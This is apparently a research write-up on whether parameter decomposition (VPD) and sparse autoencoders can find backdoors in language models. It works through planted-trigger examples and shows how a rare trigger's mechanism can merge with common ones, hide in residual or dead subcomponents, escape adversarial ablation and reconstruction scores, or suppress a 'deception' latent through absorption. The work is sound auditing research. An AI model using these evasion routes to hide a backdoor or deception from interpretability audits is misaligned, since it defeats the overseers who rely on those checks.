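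Separating the rare mechanism still saves 10 units, so VPD would separate it in an ideal network. In a real network, separation may add reconstruction error on ordinary text, because the masks can then remove $A$'s weights at $B$'s positions. With the published coefficients, separating two mechanisms with 500 uses each is worthwhile if it adds an average error of less than about 0.0001 per use. For one rare use among 1,000 common ones, the limit is about 0.000001 per common use. Networks that pack more mechanisms into a layer than it has dimensions tend to have some interference between them, and a small amount of interference would cause enough error to exceed that limit.

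A larger coefficient would strengthen the incentive, but it would also increase the penalty on other subcomponents. Giving the 1,000-and-1 case as much incentive as the even split would take a coefficient about 100 times as large. Each use of a subcomponent needed at one position in ten would then incur a total penalty of about 0.12, up from 0.0014, and VPD would drop common mechanisms whose removal did less damage than that. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with a frequency coefficient about half the importance-minimality one. In their experience, a coefficient that is too low tends to give fewer subcomponents, each responding to several unrelated things. This is some evidence that the penalty breaks up mergers, presumably between mechanisms that are both fairly common.

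The remedy therefore works best on mergers that an analyst has a fair chance of noticing anyway, because two jobs that are about equally common will both appear among the examples. An auditor could get the full incentive for separation by putting 500 triggers into each batch, but would need to know the trigger to do so.

### The description-length argument

The choice of a logarithm has a partial justification in description length. Suppose one stores a subcomponent's numbers with $b$ bits each. Rounding introduces an error $\delta$ proportional to $2^{-b}$, which affects the output only at the $S$ positions that need the subcomponent. If the damage at each of them is about $a\,\delta^n$, keeping the total below a limit $\varepsilon$ requires $S a\,\delta^n < \varepsilon$, and so

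$$b > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S + \text{constant} .$$

A subcomponent that is used more often needs more precise numbers. Since someone reading an explanation of a single input needs those numbers each time the subcomponent is used, the total length contains a term that grows like $S \log_2 S$. The formula adds 1 inside the logarithm for numerical stability. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best choice.

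The argument assumes that the same rounding error does about the same damage in every subcomponent and at every position. It also measures damage by the total over the batch, so a mechanism that rarely runs can be described more coarsely. That is reasonable for compressing a model's typical behaviour, but an auditor looking for a backdoor cares about the damage on the single input where the trigger appears, and that damage barely changes the total.

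### Mechanisms that run together

The reductions in loss shown in the table also depend on the network never needing $A$ and $B$ at the same position. If it needs them at exactly the same positions, both losses are half as large with one merged part as with two separate ones. No input in the data then uses one without the other, so whether they are one mechanism or two is largely a matter of definition. If they share neither a read nor a write direction, they will still occupy two subcomponents, but with identical causal importances.

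Partial overlap is enough to reverse the incentive to keep two mechanisms separate. Suppose two mechanisms share a direction and each is used 500 times. With the published coefficients for both penalties, merging them gives a lower total penalty once more than about 75 positions require both.

If the trigger for a rare mechanism $A$ appears only once in the batch, at a position where the network also needs $B$, a separate part for $A$ adds one use and a penalty of 0.0003, while merging adds nothing. The frequency-minimality loss then favours the merger it was meant to prevent. This could easily happen with a payload that adjusts an answer the model is already computing. However, merging still requires a shared direction, so a payload that reads and writes along its own directions cannot be merged this way.

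### Grouping subcomponents into components

When VPD isolates every piece of a backdoor, the clustering step still has to join them. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used clustering because they found most subcomponents interpretable by themselves. Clustering could matter more for a backdoor, because its detector and payload, viewed separately, look like one part that recognises an odd phrase and another that writes French.

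The method starts with every subcomponent in a group of its own and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks one of the few pairs that most reduce the cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i) ,$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in group $i$, and $s_i$ counts the positions at which the network needs at least one of them. By default, a causal importance above 0.01 counts as needed. The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits it takes to name a group, and $\alpha$ sets the price of each subcomponent that an analyst must then inspect. The final grouping is the one at which further merging stops reducing the cost.

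Suppose the detector and the payload each have one subcomponent, and both act at the trigger's last token. With 10,000 groups, merging the two saves about 13 bits each time the trigger appears, because one group has to be named instead of two. If the payload acts several tokens later, merging saves no bits on naming and adds $\alpha$ at each position where the network needs either subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect circuits whose parts act at different positions. Their example is an induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Its query and key subcomponents may never act at the same position.

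Bushnaq and colleagues' case study of closing brackets illustrates the gap. Three tokens after an opening angle bracket, the model gives the closing one a probability of 0.547. Clustering grouped together subcomponents from the value matrices of layers 1 and 2 that are needed mainly on opening angle brackets. To connect the opening bracket with the subcomponents that predict the closing one, they traced influences between subcomponents on that prompt, producing what they call an attribution graph. The same technique could connect a detector to its payload, but only on a prompt that contains the trigger.

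Under the cost formula, merging almost any two very rare subcomponents also shortens the total description, even if they are never needed at the same position. Each merger reduces $k$ by one, which slightly shortens every group name in the dataset. With 10,000 groups and 205 active subcomponents per position, this saves nearly 30,000 bits per million tokens. Merging two subcomponents that are each needed at ten of those positions, with no overlap, adds only $20\alpha$ bits, so it shortens the total unless $\alpha$ is above roughly 1,500. By Bushnaq and colleagues' rule of thumb, merging two equally common subcomponents that coincide nine times out of ten requires an $\alpha$ below about 60. A detector and its payload might therefore end up in the same group after all, but an auditor could not infer from this that they belong together.

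### Other ways of grouping

An alternative is to group subcomponents by their effects instead of by when the network needs them. Mayner compared ten measures of similarity in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal experiment described on an undated page on Goodfire's site. He fixed his main prediction in advance, expecting a measure called Fisher, which compares how two subcomponents influence the output, to do better than co-occurrence.

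The prediction failed. On 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping by co-occurrence scored 0.99 for matching the true groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Fisher scored −0.01, and the best alternative that used gradients reached 0.25. Co-occurrence scored 0.98 when the cut-off for counting a subcomponent as needed was 0.1, but only 0.76 when it was 0.01, which is VPD's default.

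Mayner also built artificial cases with known groups. In 27 of them, co-occurrence carried no information and stayed at chance, while Fisher scored 0.36. He treats this as a check on the instrument, not as evidence that Fisher works whenever co-occurrence fails. In another set of cases, independent triggers had the same effect on the output, and co-occurrence beat Fisher by 0.48. A backdoor that makes a model write French is a case of this second kind. A measure based on effects would tend to group the backdoor's payload with the machinery for ordinary French, recreating at the grouping stage the merger that VPD had avoided.

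Mayner could not carry out his original plan on the 67-million-parameter language model because the dataset did not record which document each passage came from. He ran an amended test instead, fixing its protocol before computing any results, and again found that co-occurrence did better than two gradient-based measures. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", which the model should continue with "her". Removing the groups selected by co-occurrence lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the groups selected by the gradient-based measures.

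These results support using co-occurrence for common mechanisms whose pieces act at the same token position. The toy networks take a single vector as input and have no token positions, so they cannot test whether a method links a detector to a payload at a later position. The language-model test used 977 sequences, or about 500,000 tokens, in which a trigger that occurs once per 100,000 tokens would appear about five times.

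Counting co-occurrence by sequence instead of by token would be a natural thing to try. Most of the common subcomponents would then co-occur with nearly everything, but rare ones would not. If a detector and a payload were each active in the same five sequences out of 977, coincidence would be very unlikely. This works only if the payload has its own subcomponent, because a payload merged with the machinery for ordinary French would also be active wherever the text is French.

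## When a rare mechanism stays in the residual or in unused parts

A mechanism with its own read and write directions cannot merge with a common one, but an analyst may still never see it. VPD's subcomponents and Δ-components always add up to the original weights, because Δ is defined as whatever the subcomponents leave out. The sum would be exact even if every subcomponent were zero and Δ contained the whole network. An exact sum therefore shows that mechanism $A$'s weights are included somewhere, but they may be in a part that no one would examine.

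### The penalty on the Δ-component

Two features of VPD discourage it from leaving computation in Δ. One is the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues fix the causal importance of every Δ-component at 0, so the masks remove a random or adversarial share of it at each position. If the output depends on Δ there, the reconstruction error rises. The other is a penalty on squared size,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Delta-L2}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\left(\Delta^l_{i,j}\right)^2 ,$$

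where $l$ runs over the matrices and $N$ is the number of weights in them, about 28.3 million. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because the reconstruction losses never reach zero in practice, and because Δ can have any rank and so could hold more complicated machinery than a subcomponent can.

If $A$'s trigger never appears in the data, the squared penalty is the only loss that affects where the detector's weights go. If a share $q$ of the detector remains in Δ, at right angles to everything else there, VPD's coefficient of $10^7$ makes the penalty

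$$\frac{10^7}{N}\, q^2 \sigma^2 \approx 0.35\, q^2\sigma^2 ,$$

where $\sigma = \lVert u_A\rVert\,\lVert v_A\rVert$ is the size of the detector's rank-one matrix.

This formula does not include activation frequency. Leaving a detector of size 1 entirely in Δ adds 0.35 to the loss, more than the 0.22 that the importance and frequency penalties on all the subcomponents add at the end of training. The squared penalty accounts for 24.0 of the final total loss of 24.62. The squared penalty therefore guards against leaving a mechanism with large weights in Δ, even without an example of the trigger.

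The safeguard weakens quickly as weights get smaller. Leaving a detector of size 0.1 in Δ adds a penalty of 0.0035, and leaving one of size 0.01 adds 0.000035. Small weights can still have a large effect, because the signal a detector writes is its size multiplied by the strength of the activation it reads, and the penalty doesn't depend on the activation. Spreading a mechanism across matrices also lowers the penalty for leaving it in Δ. If $n$ matrices contribute equally to a trigger signal of total strength $E$, and their contributions add, each needs a piece of size $E/n$. The squared sizes then sum to $E^2/n$, so spreading a detector evenly over 24 matrices divides the penalty by 24. The detector in the language-switching model is spread out in roughly this way, across many attention heads.

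At the end of training, the mean squared entry of Δ was $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$. Multiplying by the number of entries, $N$, gives a total squared size of about 68, which is equal to that of 68 separate rank-one mechanisms of size 1, or 6,800 of size 0.1. Most of it is probably noise, but the total is large enough to include a weak backdoor.

VPD cannot reduce Δ to zero in some matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 512 subcomponents for each 768 × 768 query and key matrix, which determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads from. If such a matrix has full rank, as trained matrices usually do, 512 rank-one subcomponents cannot add up to it, and at least 256 independent directions must stay in Δ. The squared penalty is lowest when those are the matrix's weakest directions, so a faint trigger detector in a query or key matrix is a natural candidate to stay in Δ. The other matrices have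 at least 1,024 subcomponents each, enough to cover them fully, so anything left in their Δ reflects incomplete training or competition from the other losses.

More subcomponents for the query and key matrices would remove that limit, and a larger coefficient would increase the penalty for leaving small mechanisms in Δ. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend raising the coefficient by factors of ten until the subcomponents alone, with no masking, reproduce the model's outputs with negligible error. They consider it safe to overshoot by a lot. But the recommended stopping point depends on an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't account for weights that ordinary text does not use. Some targeted methods instead use Δ deliberately as a catch-all.

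### Subcomponents counted as dead

A mechanism moved out of Δ may still end up in a subcomponent that nobody examines. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its mean causal importance exceeds $10^{-6}$, which makes 9,972 of VPD's 38,912 subcomponents alive and 28,940 dead. They labelled only the 10,000 subcomponents that fire most often, almost exactly the number alive, because they judged the rest to fire too rarely to label reliably.

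Ignoring dead subcomponents is harmless if they are empty, as they are in small test models. In their earlier paper on stochastic parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues gave 20 subcomponents to a model that compresses five features into two dimensions. Five subcomponents learned one feature each, and the other 15 shrank to a negligible size. They shrank because random masks partly switch on every supposedly unneeded subcomponent, so any weights in it that react to the data cause errors, and training removes those weights. But every feature of that small model appears in its training data. Weights that react to nothing in the data cause no errors under any mask, so training does not push them to shrink.

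Counting ranks suggests that the language model's dead subcomponents and Δ-components are not all empty. Layer 1 has six matrices, each of rank at most 768, but only 848 alive subcomponents among them. If the matrices have full rank, their ranks total 4,608, so at least 3,760 independent directions in that layer lie outside the alive subcomponents. The same calculation for all four layers gives at least 8,460 directions out of 18,432. Many of these may be left over from random initialization. A backdoor whose trigger is absent from the decomposition data would be among them.

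It would not necessarily sit there in one piece. Put the write directions of one matrix's dead subcomponents side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, and their read directions as the columns of $V$. Their sum is $UV^\top$, and for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$UV^\top = (UR)(R^{-1}V^\top).$$

The right-hand side is a different set of rank-one parts with the same sum. Both sets have the same squared penalty, and if the data never use these weights, all the other losses are the same too. Nothing in training favours a set in which one subcomponent equals $A$'s detector over a set in which hundreds each contain a trace of it. An auditor who inspects dead subcomponents one at a time may therefore find nothing recognisable, even when together they contain the whole backdoor. The weights can also end up in alive subcomponents, because adding some of $v_A$ to the read direction of a common part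 has no effect on text without the trigger, and other parts can correct the sum.

VPD's training schedule makes this mixing likely at the start. Before the main run, Bushnaq and colleagues train the subcomponents for 400 steps against the squared penalty alone, which splits the weights without using any text. The main run then reorganises the parts that matter on the training text, but the rest can stay as the first 400 steps and later incidental updates left them.

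When the trigger does appear in the data, VPD may isolate $A$ properly, but the analyst may still discard it if the network needs it too rarely to clear the threshold. How rare is too rare depends partly on how many tokens are included in the mean. Bushnaq and colleagues don't specify that number in their summary of the decomposition, but their training recipe recommends averaging over a batch, which was 32,768 tokens in the main run.

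When the mean is taken over one batch, a single use at full importance contributes 1/32,768, or about 0.00003, which is well above the threshold. However, a rare trigger will usually be absent from the batch. Over 100 million tokens, the trigger would appear many times, but a part needs more than 100 uses at full importance to count as alive. The table shows the chance that a perfectly isolated subcomponent counts as alive, assuming that its causal importance is 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and that triggers occur independently.

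| How often the network needs the part | Mean over 32,768 tokens | Mean over 1 million tokens | Mean over 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 tokens | 28% | over 99.9% | about 100% |
| 1 in 1 million tokens | 3% | 26% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million tokens | 0.3% | 0.5% | about 0% |

In the running example, the network needs $A$ once in 100,000 tokens. A single batch would leave $A$'s subcomponents on the dead list about 72 per cent of the time, even though their true mean is ten times the threshold. A larger sample fixes this case but makes matters slightly worse for the rarest triggers, because the measured mean then settles below the threshold.

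Bushnaq and colleagues prefer a subcomponent's mean causal importance to a count of how often it fires, because many subcomponents have tiny firings that mean nothing. But the mean is the same for a subcomponent with a causal importance of 1 at one position in a million and another with 0.0001 at one position in a hundred. Recording each subcomponent's highest causal importance as well would distinguish them with almost no extra computation, but only if the sample contains the trigger and the predicted causal importance there is correct.

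### Causal importance on an unseen trigger

The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, judging from its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It takes the activations that enter all 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers per token, and passes them through eight transformer layers that can attend to both earlier and later tokens.

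The network generalises well to text like its training data. The reconstruction error under random masks was 0.242 on the training text at the final step and 0.238 on evaluation text. But if no training text needs a subcomponent, the importance-minimality loss lowers its predicted value until it reaches 0, which is correct on all 13.1 billion tokens. When a trigger that was absent from training then appears, the activations point in a direction that the network has never received as input, and nothing in training determined what it should output there. It may raise the value to 1, but 0 is at least as plausible, since that was correct for the subcomponent on every earlier input.

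The backdoored model agrees that Quito is the capital of Peru when "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question. If the backdoor's subcomponents have a predicted causal importance of 0 on this prompt, the list of parts that the network needs omits them. Running only the listed parts might give the answer Lima, and the analyst would then have a clear explanation of an answer that the original model did not give. An analyst who looks only at the list would miss this mistake, but comparing the two outputs on this prompt would reveal it, since the KL divergence between them would be several nats. A nat is the unit of both KL divergence and prediction loss here, and an increase of one nat in the loss on a token means that its predicted probability has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

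There is a measure that does not rely on the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues define a subcomponent's activation as

$$a_c = \lVert U_c\rVert\, V_c^\top x ,$$

which is the strength of the input along the read direction, scaled by the length of the write direction. If one subcomponent contains $A$'s detector, this number jumps when the trigger appears, whatever the predicted causal importance. A large activation in a part that is normally silent would be a warning sign, although not proof, because later computations may cancel what the part writes. If the detector's weights are scattered over hundreds of dead subcomponents, the jump may be too small in each to notice.

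The earlier stochastic method made its predictions from this kind of number alone. Each subcomponent had its own very small network, which received the strength of the input along that subcomponent's read direction. This does not solve the problem either, because an unseen trigger would produce a value outside the network's training range, where its output would again be extrapolation.

An analyst who has the triggered prompt can fit causal importances directly to it instead of using the predicted ones. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for their attribution graphs, using 2,000 to 4,000 optimisation steps per prompt. The fit can correct a wrong prediction, but it selects only from the existing subcomponents, so it cannot gather a scattered mechanism into one part.

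### What adversarial ablation can expose

It might seem that VPD's adversary should catch these failures, since its purpose is to find masks that break the decomposition. It does catch a closely related one, the lookup-table decomposition described earlier. If $\theta$ stands for all the original weights and $\theta_x$ for the part invented for input $x$, the leftover part is

$$\theta_{\text{rest}} = \theta - \sum_x \theta_x .$$

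$\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains all the real mechanisms, mixed with corrections for the invented parts, but its causal importance is 0 on every input, so the decomposition treats it as unneeded. The squared penalty is also zero, because nothing is left for Δ.

The adversary leaves some of the unneeded parts switched on, and the output must still stay the same. This prevents a decomposition from storing a network's general machinery in parts labeled unused, at least when that machinery reacts to the training text. Random masks impose the same requirement on average, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that training without an adversary produces decompositions that perform worse than random under some masks.

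In their work on single prompts, they looked for the subcomponents that make the model close an angle bracket. A test that removed all unneeded subcomponents together left 14, which predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial masks. An adversarial search kept 158. An analyst with a triggered prompt could use the adversarial search to avoid mistaking a small part of a backdoor for the whole of it.

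Even on ordinary text, VPD meets the requirement only approximately. The KL divergence rises as the adversarial search lengthens, from 0.83 after 20 steps to 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

A longer search would not find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the text. The adversary solves

$$\max_{r}\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\, f(x_b \mid W'(r))\big),$$

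where $f(x \mid W)$ is the model's output on input $x$ with weights $W$, $D$ is the KL divergence, $x_1, \dots, x_B$ are the sequences in a batch, and $r$ determines how much of each unneeded part the masked weights $W'$ retain. The maximum is over $r$ only, because the inputs come from the dataset. At every position without the trigger, $A$'s detector adds $m_A u_A (v_A^\top x) = 0$ for every value of its mask $m_A$. The adversary can remove the detector, restore it or set it to any value in between without changing the divergence. To expose it, the search would have to cover inputs as well as masks, which is a different and much harder problem because there are vastly more possible token sequences than anyone could try.

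The published evaluation uses 128 sequences of 512 tokens, or 65,536 tokens. A trigger that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has about a 48 per cent chance of appearing there, and one that occurs once in a million has about a 6 per cent chance. If the trigger appears once, and removing $A$ causes an error of 10 nats, the average rises by 0.00015, which is too little to change the reported 0.83.

Bushnaq and colleagues also restrict the adversary in a way that works against this use. During evaluation, it must apply one setting per subcomponent to the whole batch, so that it finds systematic defects that affect many inputs. They do this because networks that pack many circuits into a layer have small amounts of interference between those circuits, normally of both signs. An adversary free to adapt to each input could remove all the interference of one sign and keep the other, and so break a decomposition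 that most people would consider correct. They therefore argue that a lack of robustness may not matter if it affects only a few inputs and the model behaves as expected on the vast majority.

That standard is sensible for someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology without damaging the rest. An auditor looking for a backdoor needs nearly the opposite, because the few exceptional inputs are the ones that matter. Lifting the restriction would not meet this need, because the adversary would then flag harmless interference on ordinary inputs and would still miss any triggers absent from the data.

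### Reconstruction scores

The usual evidence that a decomposition is complete is that it behaves like the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the average next-token prediction loss on validation text, with Δ removed and several kinds of mask applied. They also report the pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original model's training it took to reach the same loss.

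| Parts in use | Validation loss (nats) | Gap to original | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | – | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
| Causal importances used as masks | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
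| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The row for all subcomponents shows how much Δ contributes on ordinary text. The contribution is small in terms of loss but equivalent to 17.6 percentage points of pretraining compute. The rows below it test whether the subcomponents VPD marks as needed are enough on their own. The results are respectable by the field's standards. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10 per cent of pretraining compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD decomposes every layer at once. They caution that this comparison assumes both models were trained with similar efficiency.

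None of these figures would reveal a missing backdoor. Suppose losing the mechanism raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a million. That divides the token's probability by about 22,000 but adds only 0.00001 to the average loss. The gaps in the table are 1,000 to 31,000 times as large. A 10-nat error would have to occur on one token in a thousand to raise the average by 0.01, the smallest gap in the table.

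Using more validation text would not be a practical solution. If the difference in loss between the two models varies from token to token with a standard deviation of half a nat, detecting an average shift of 0.00001 nats takes about 10 billion tokens. A slight inaccuracy in some common mechanism could also cause a shift of that size.

The sign of the change in validation loss may also be misleading, because validation loss measures how well a model predicts the text that actually follows. If a trigger phrase occurs in ordinary English text, the original language-switching model predicts French and does badly, while a decomposition that has lost the backdoor predicts English and does better. The omission would then look like a small improvement. KL divergence from the original model avoids this problem because it counts any departure from the original's output as an error, even if it improves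 the prediction.

If the text contains the trigger, the largest individual errors would be more informative than the average. But ordinary faults in the decomposition could cause many of those large errors. With an average divergence of 0.24 under random masks, as many as 24,000 positions in every million could have an error of 10 nats or more, and only one of them would be the trigger.

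## Absorption, hedging and missing latents in sparse autoencoders

An SAE has no Δ-component, so a rare feature without a latent ends up in the reconstruction error. A rare feature with a latent can also cause problems, because the sparsity penalty affects how latents divide the reconstruction when several features appear together. The rare latent may stop a common latent that an auditor relies on from activating.

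### How absorption lowers the penalty

Suppose a model has a general feature $P$, present whenever it deceives someone, and a rarer feature $C$, present only when a particular trigger has set off the deception. $C$ then never appears without $P$. Let their directions $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors, and let each feature have size 1 when present. The activation vector is $p$ on ordinary deceptive inputs and $p + c$ on triggered ones.

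An SAE with a separate latent for each feature uses two units of activation on a triggered input, one for $p$ and one for $c$. It can use less if $C$'s latent turns towards $p$ and points along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. That latent rebuilds the whole vector by itself, since

$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c ,$$

and $P$'s latent can stay silent. Reconstruction is perfect either way, but the total activation falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With $\lambda = 0.4$, and allowing for the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes, the loss on each triggered input falls from 0.72 to 0.53. As with the gain from a single latent, the trigger's frequency does not change the sign of the saving. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations have a similar incentive, because absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

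The rare latent survives, and absorption increases its benefit. Adding a latent for $C$ lowers the loss on a triggered input by 0.64 without absorption and by 0.83 with it. But absorption makes the general latent less reliable. If an auditor has labelled $P$'s latent "deception", it will fire on ordinary deceptive text but not when the trigger appears. Tests on ordinary text would not reveal this gap.

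Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that a sparsity penalty rewards it to any degree. In their construction, a number $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. On a triggered input, $P$'s latent fires at $1-\delta$, while $C$'s latent fires at 1 and contributes $c + \delta p$. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$, which falls to 1 because the construction does not charge for the growing length of $c + \delta p$. The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) do charge for it, by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction. The total is then

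$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2} ,$$

which falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. Even slight absorption therefore lowers the loss. But the average saving is proportional to $C$'s frequency, so the gradient towards absorption is weak when $C$ is very rare, and $P$'s latent might still fire on triggered inputs when training ends.

Chanin and colleagues checked the proof on artificial data with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features appeared independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature appeared only alongside a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on exactly those inputs. Absorption was partial when the data was less regular. In a version where the common feature varied in size, its latent fired at 0.22 when the size was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. In another version, the rarer feature appeared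 alone 5 per cent of the time, and the common latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. A monitor that ignores weak activations could miss some of these cases.

The model still represents $P$ on triggered inputs. Its activation vector contains $p$ in full, so projecting that vector onto $p$ gives $p^\top(p+c) = 1$ even when $P$'s latent is 0. In Chanin and colleagues' construction, the direction of $P$'s latent stays correct, so an auditor could take $p$ from the SAE without an example of the trigger. In a real network, other features overlap with $p$, which would make the projection noisier than the latent's own activation.

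### First letters

The evidence for absorption in language models comes from a spelling task. Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked it to continue the pattern with a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. They then searched SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection, for the latent that best matched the probe.

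In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81 out of a possible 1. It does not fire on the word "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly and so contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Removing latent 1085 affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers took out its component along the probe, removing the rest had no significant effect.

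An auditor could search for such latents without a trigger by listing every direction that overlaps with a known general one. This would work well in the deception example, because the absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $P$. A similarity of 0.12 stands out less. It is higher than the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, but many harmless latents on related topics could overlap by as much.

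To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted words that the probe classified correctly but the main latents missed, where one other latent carried the spelling information instead. They counted a word only if that latent affected the spelling much more than any other did, so they probably undercounted. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their method stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to a later token. SAEBench, a later suite of tests, avoids this limit by measuring each latent's contribution along the probe's direction and skipping the removal step (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*).

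*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49, measured with SAEBench, for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents, 40 of them active on an average token. The paper also shows absorption developing as dictionaries grow. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. An SAE with 1,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and the female-word latent no longer fired on those names.

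A larger dictionary is the obvious way to give a rare trigger its own latent, but it also makes the general latents less dependable. The spelling results do not show how often this would happen with a planted trigger, since words like "short" are much more common than a phrase chosen to be rare.

### Hedging

If the dictionary has a latent for $P$ but none for $C$, $P$'s latent can take on a little of $C$'s direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, attribute this to reconstruction error, which is lower when the SAE reconstructs both features imperfectly than when it reconstructs only one perfectly.

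The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose $P$'s latent has an activation of 1 whenever $P$ is present and 0 otherwise. The squared error is lowest when the SAE's constant offset equals the average activation vector without $P$, and the latent's direction equals the difference between the averages with and without $P$. That direction is $p + tc$, where

$$t = \Pr(C \mid P) - \Pr(C \mid \text{not } P) .$$

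If $C$ never appears without $P$, the tilt $t$ is simply the share of $P$'s appearances that include $C$.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on two artificial features. The rarer feature appeared 20 per cent of the time that the common one did, and never without it. The latent tilted towards the rarer feature by about 0.25, slightly more than the 0.2 that the formula gives. This is partly because the latent can also respond to the rarer feature and fire more strongly when it is present. With that included, and with no offset, the best tilt is 0.236. When the two features were independent, the latent did not tilt, and the offset absorbed 0.2 of the second feature, as the formula predicts. When the second feature was less likely to appear with the first than without it, the latent tilted away from the second.

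A stronger sparsity penalty removed the tilt between two features that were only correlated. It did not remove the tilt when the rarer feature occurred only alongside the common one, because in that case the tilt causes no additional firing.

For a rare trigger, the tilt is far too small for an auditor to find it by examining the common latent's direction. If $C$ is present in one of every 10,000 appearances of $P$, $t$ is 0.0001, about 200 times smaller than the typical cosine similarity between two random directions in Gemma's activations. In the earlier two-mechanism example, where $A$ and $B$ never occur together, the formula gives a tilt of about $-0.00001$.

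The table compares the possible outcomes on a triggered input, ignoring the penalty's slight shrinkage.

| Dictionary | Activation of $P$'s latent | Activation of $C$'s latent | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| No latent for $C$, which is in 1 of 10,000 appearances of $P$ | 1.0001 | – | about 1 |

An auditor who monitors the deception latent is therefore better off if $C$ has no latent, because the deception latent still fires on triggered inputs. However, nothing in the dictionary shows what made it fire.

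Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging in SAEs for real language models. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it alongside an unextended copy, and measured how much more the old latents moved along the new latents' directions than along random ones. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tested. When they added a single latent in one case, it came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new direction was one for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets and other files. Extending a dictionary can expose a hidden relation between two fairly common features, but a tilt of 0.0001 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

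### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Whether $C$ gets a latent depends mainly on how often it occurs and how large the dictionary is. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this relation in three SAEs trained on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and estimated how often each name occurs in the training text. They prompted the model with each concept, had a language model describe the five latents that fired most strongly, and had a person judge whether any description singled out that concept.

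In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. Alive latents are those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Alive latents | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
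| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a mechanism that fires once in 100,000 tokens would probably have a latent in even the smallest of the three SAEs. It might well lack one in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 or 65,000 latents, if the rule extends to smaller SAEs and other models. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an SAE would need about a billion alive latents to capture a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. For a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, such an SAE would have about 4.6 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the model itself. Training data would also have to grow in proportion to the number of latents, so going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would take roughly 7,000 times the compute.

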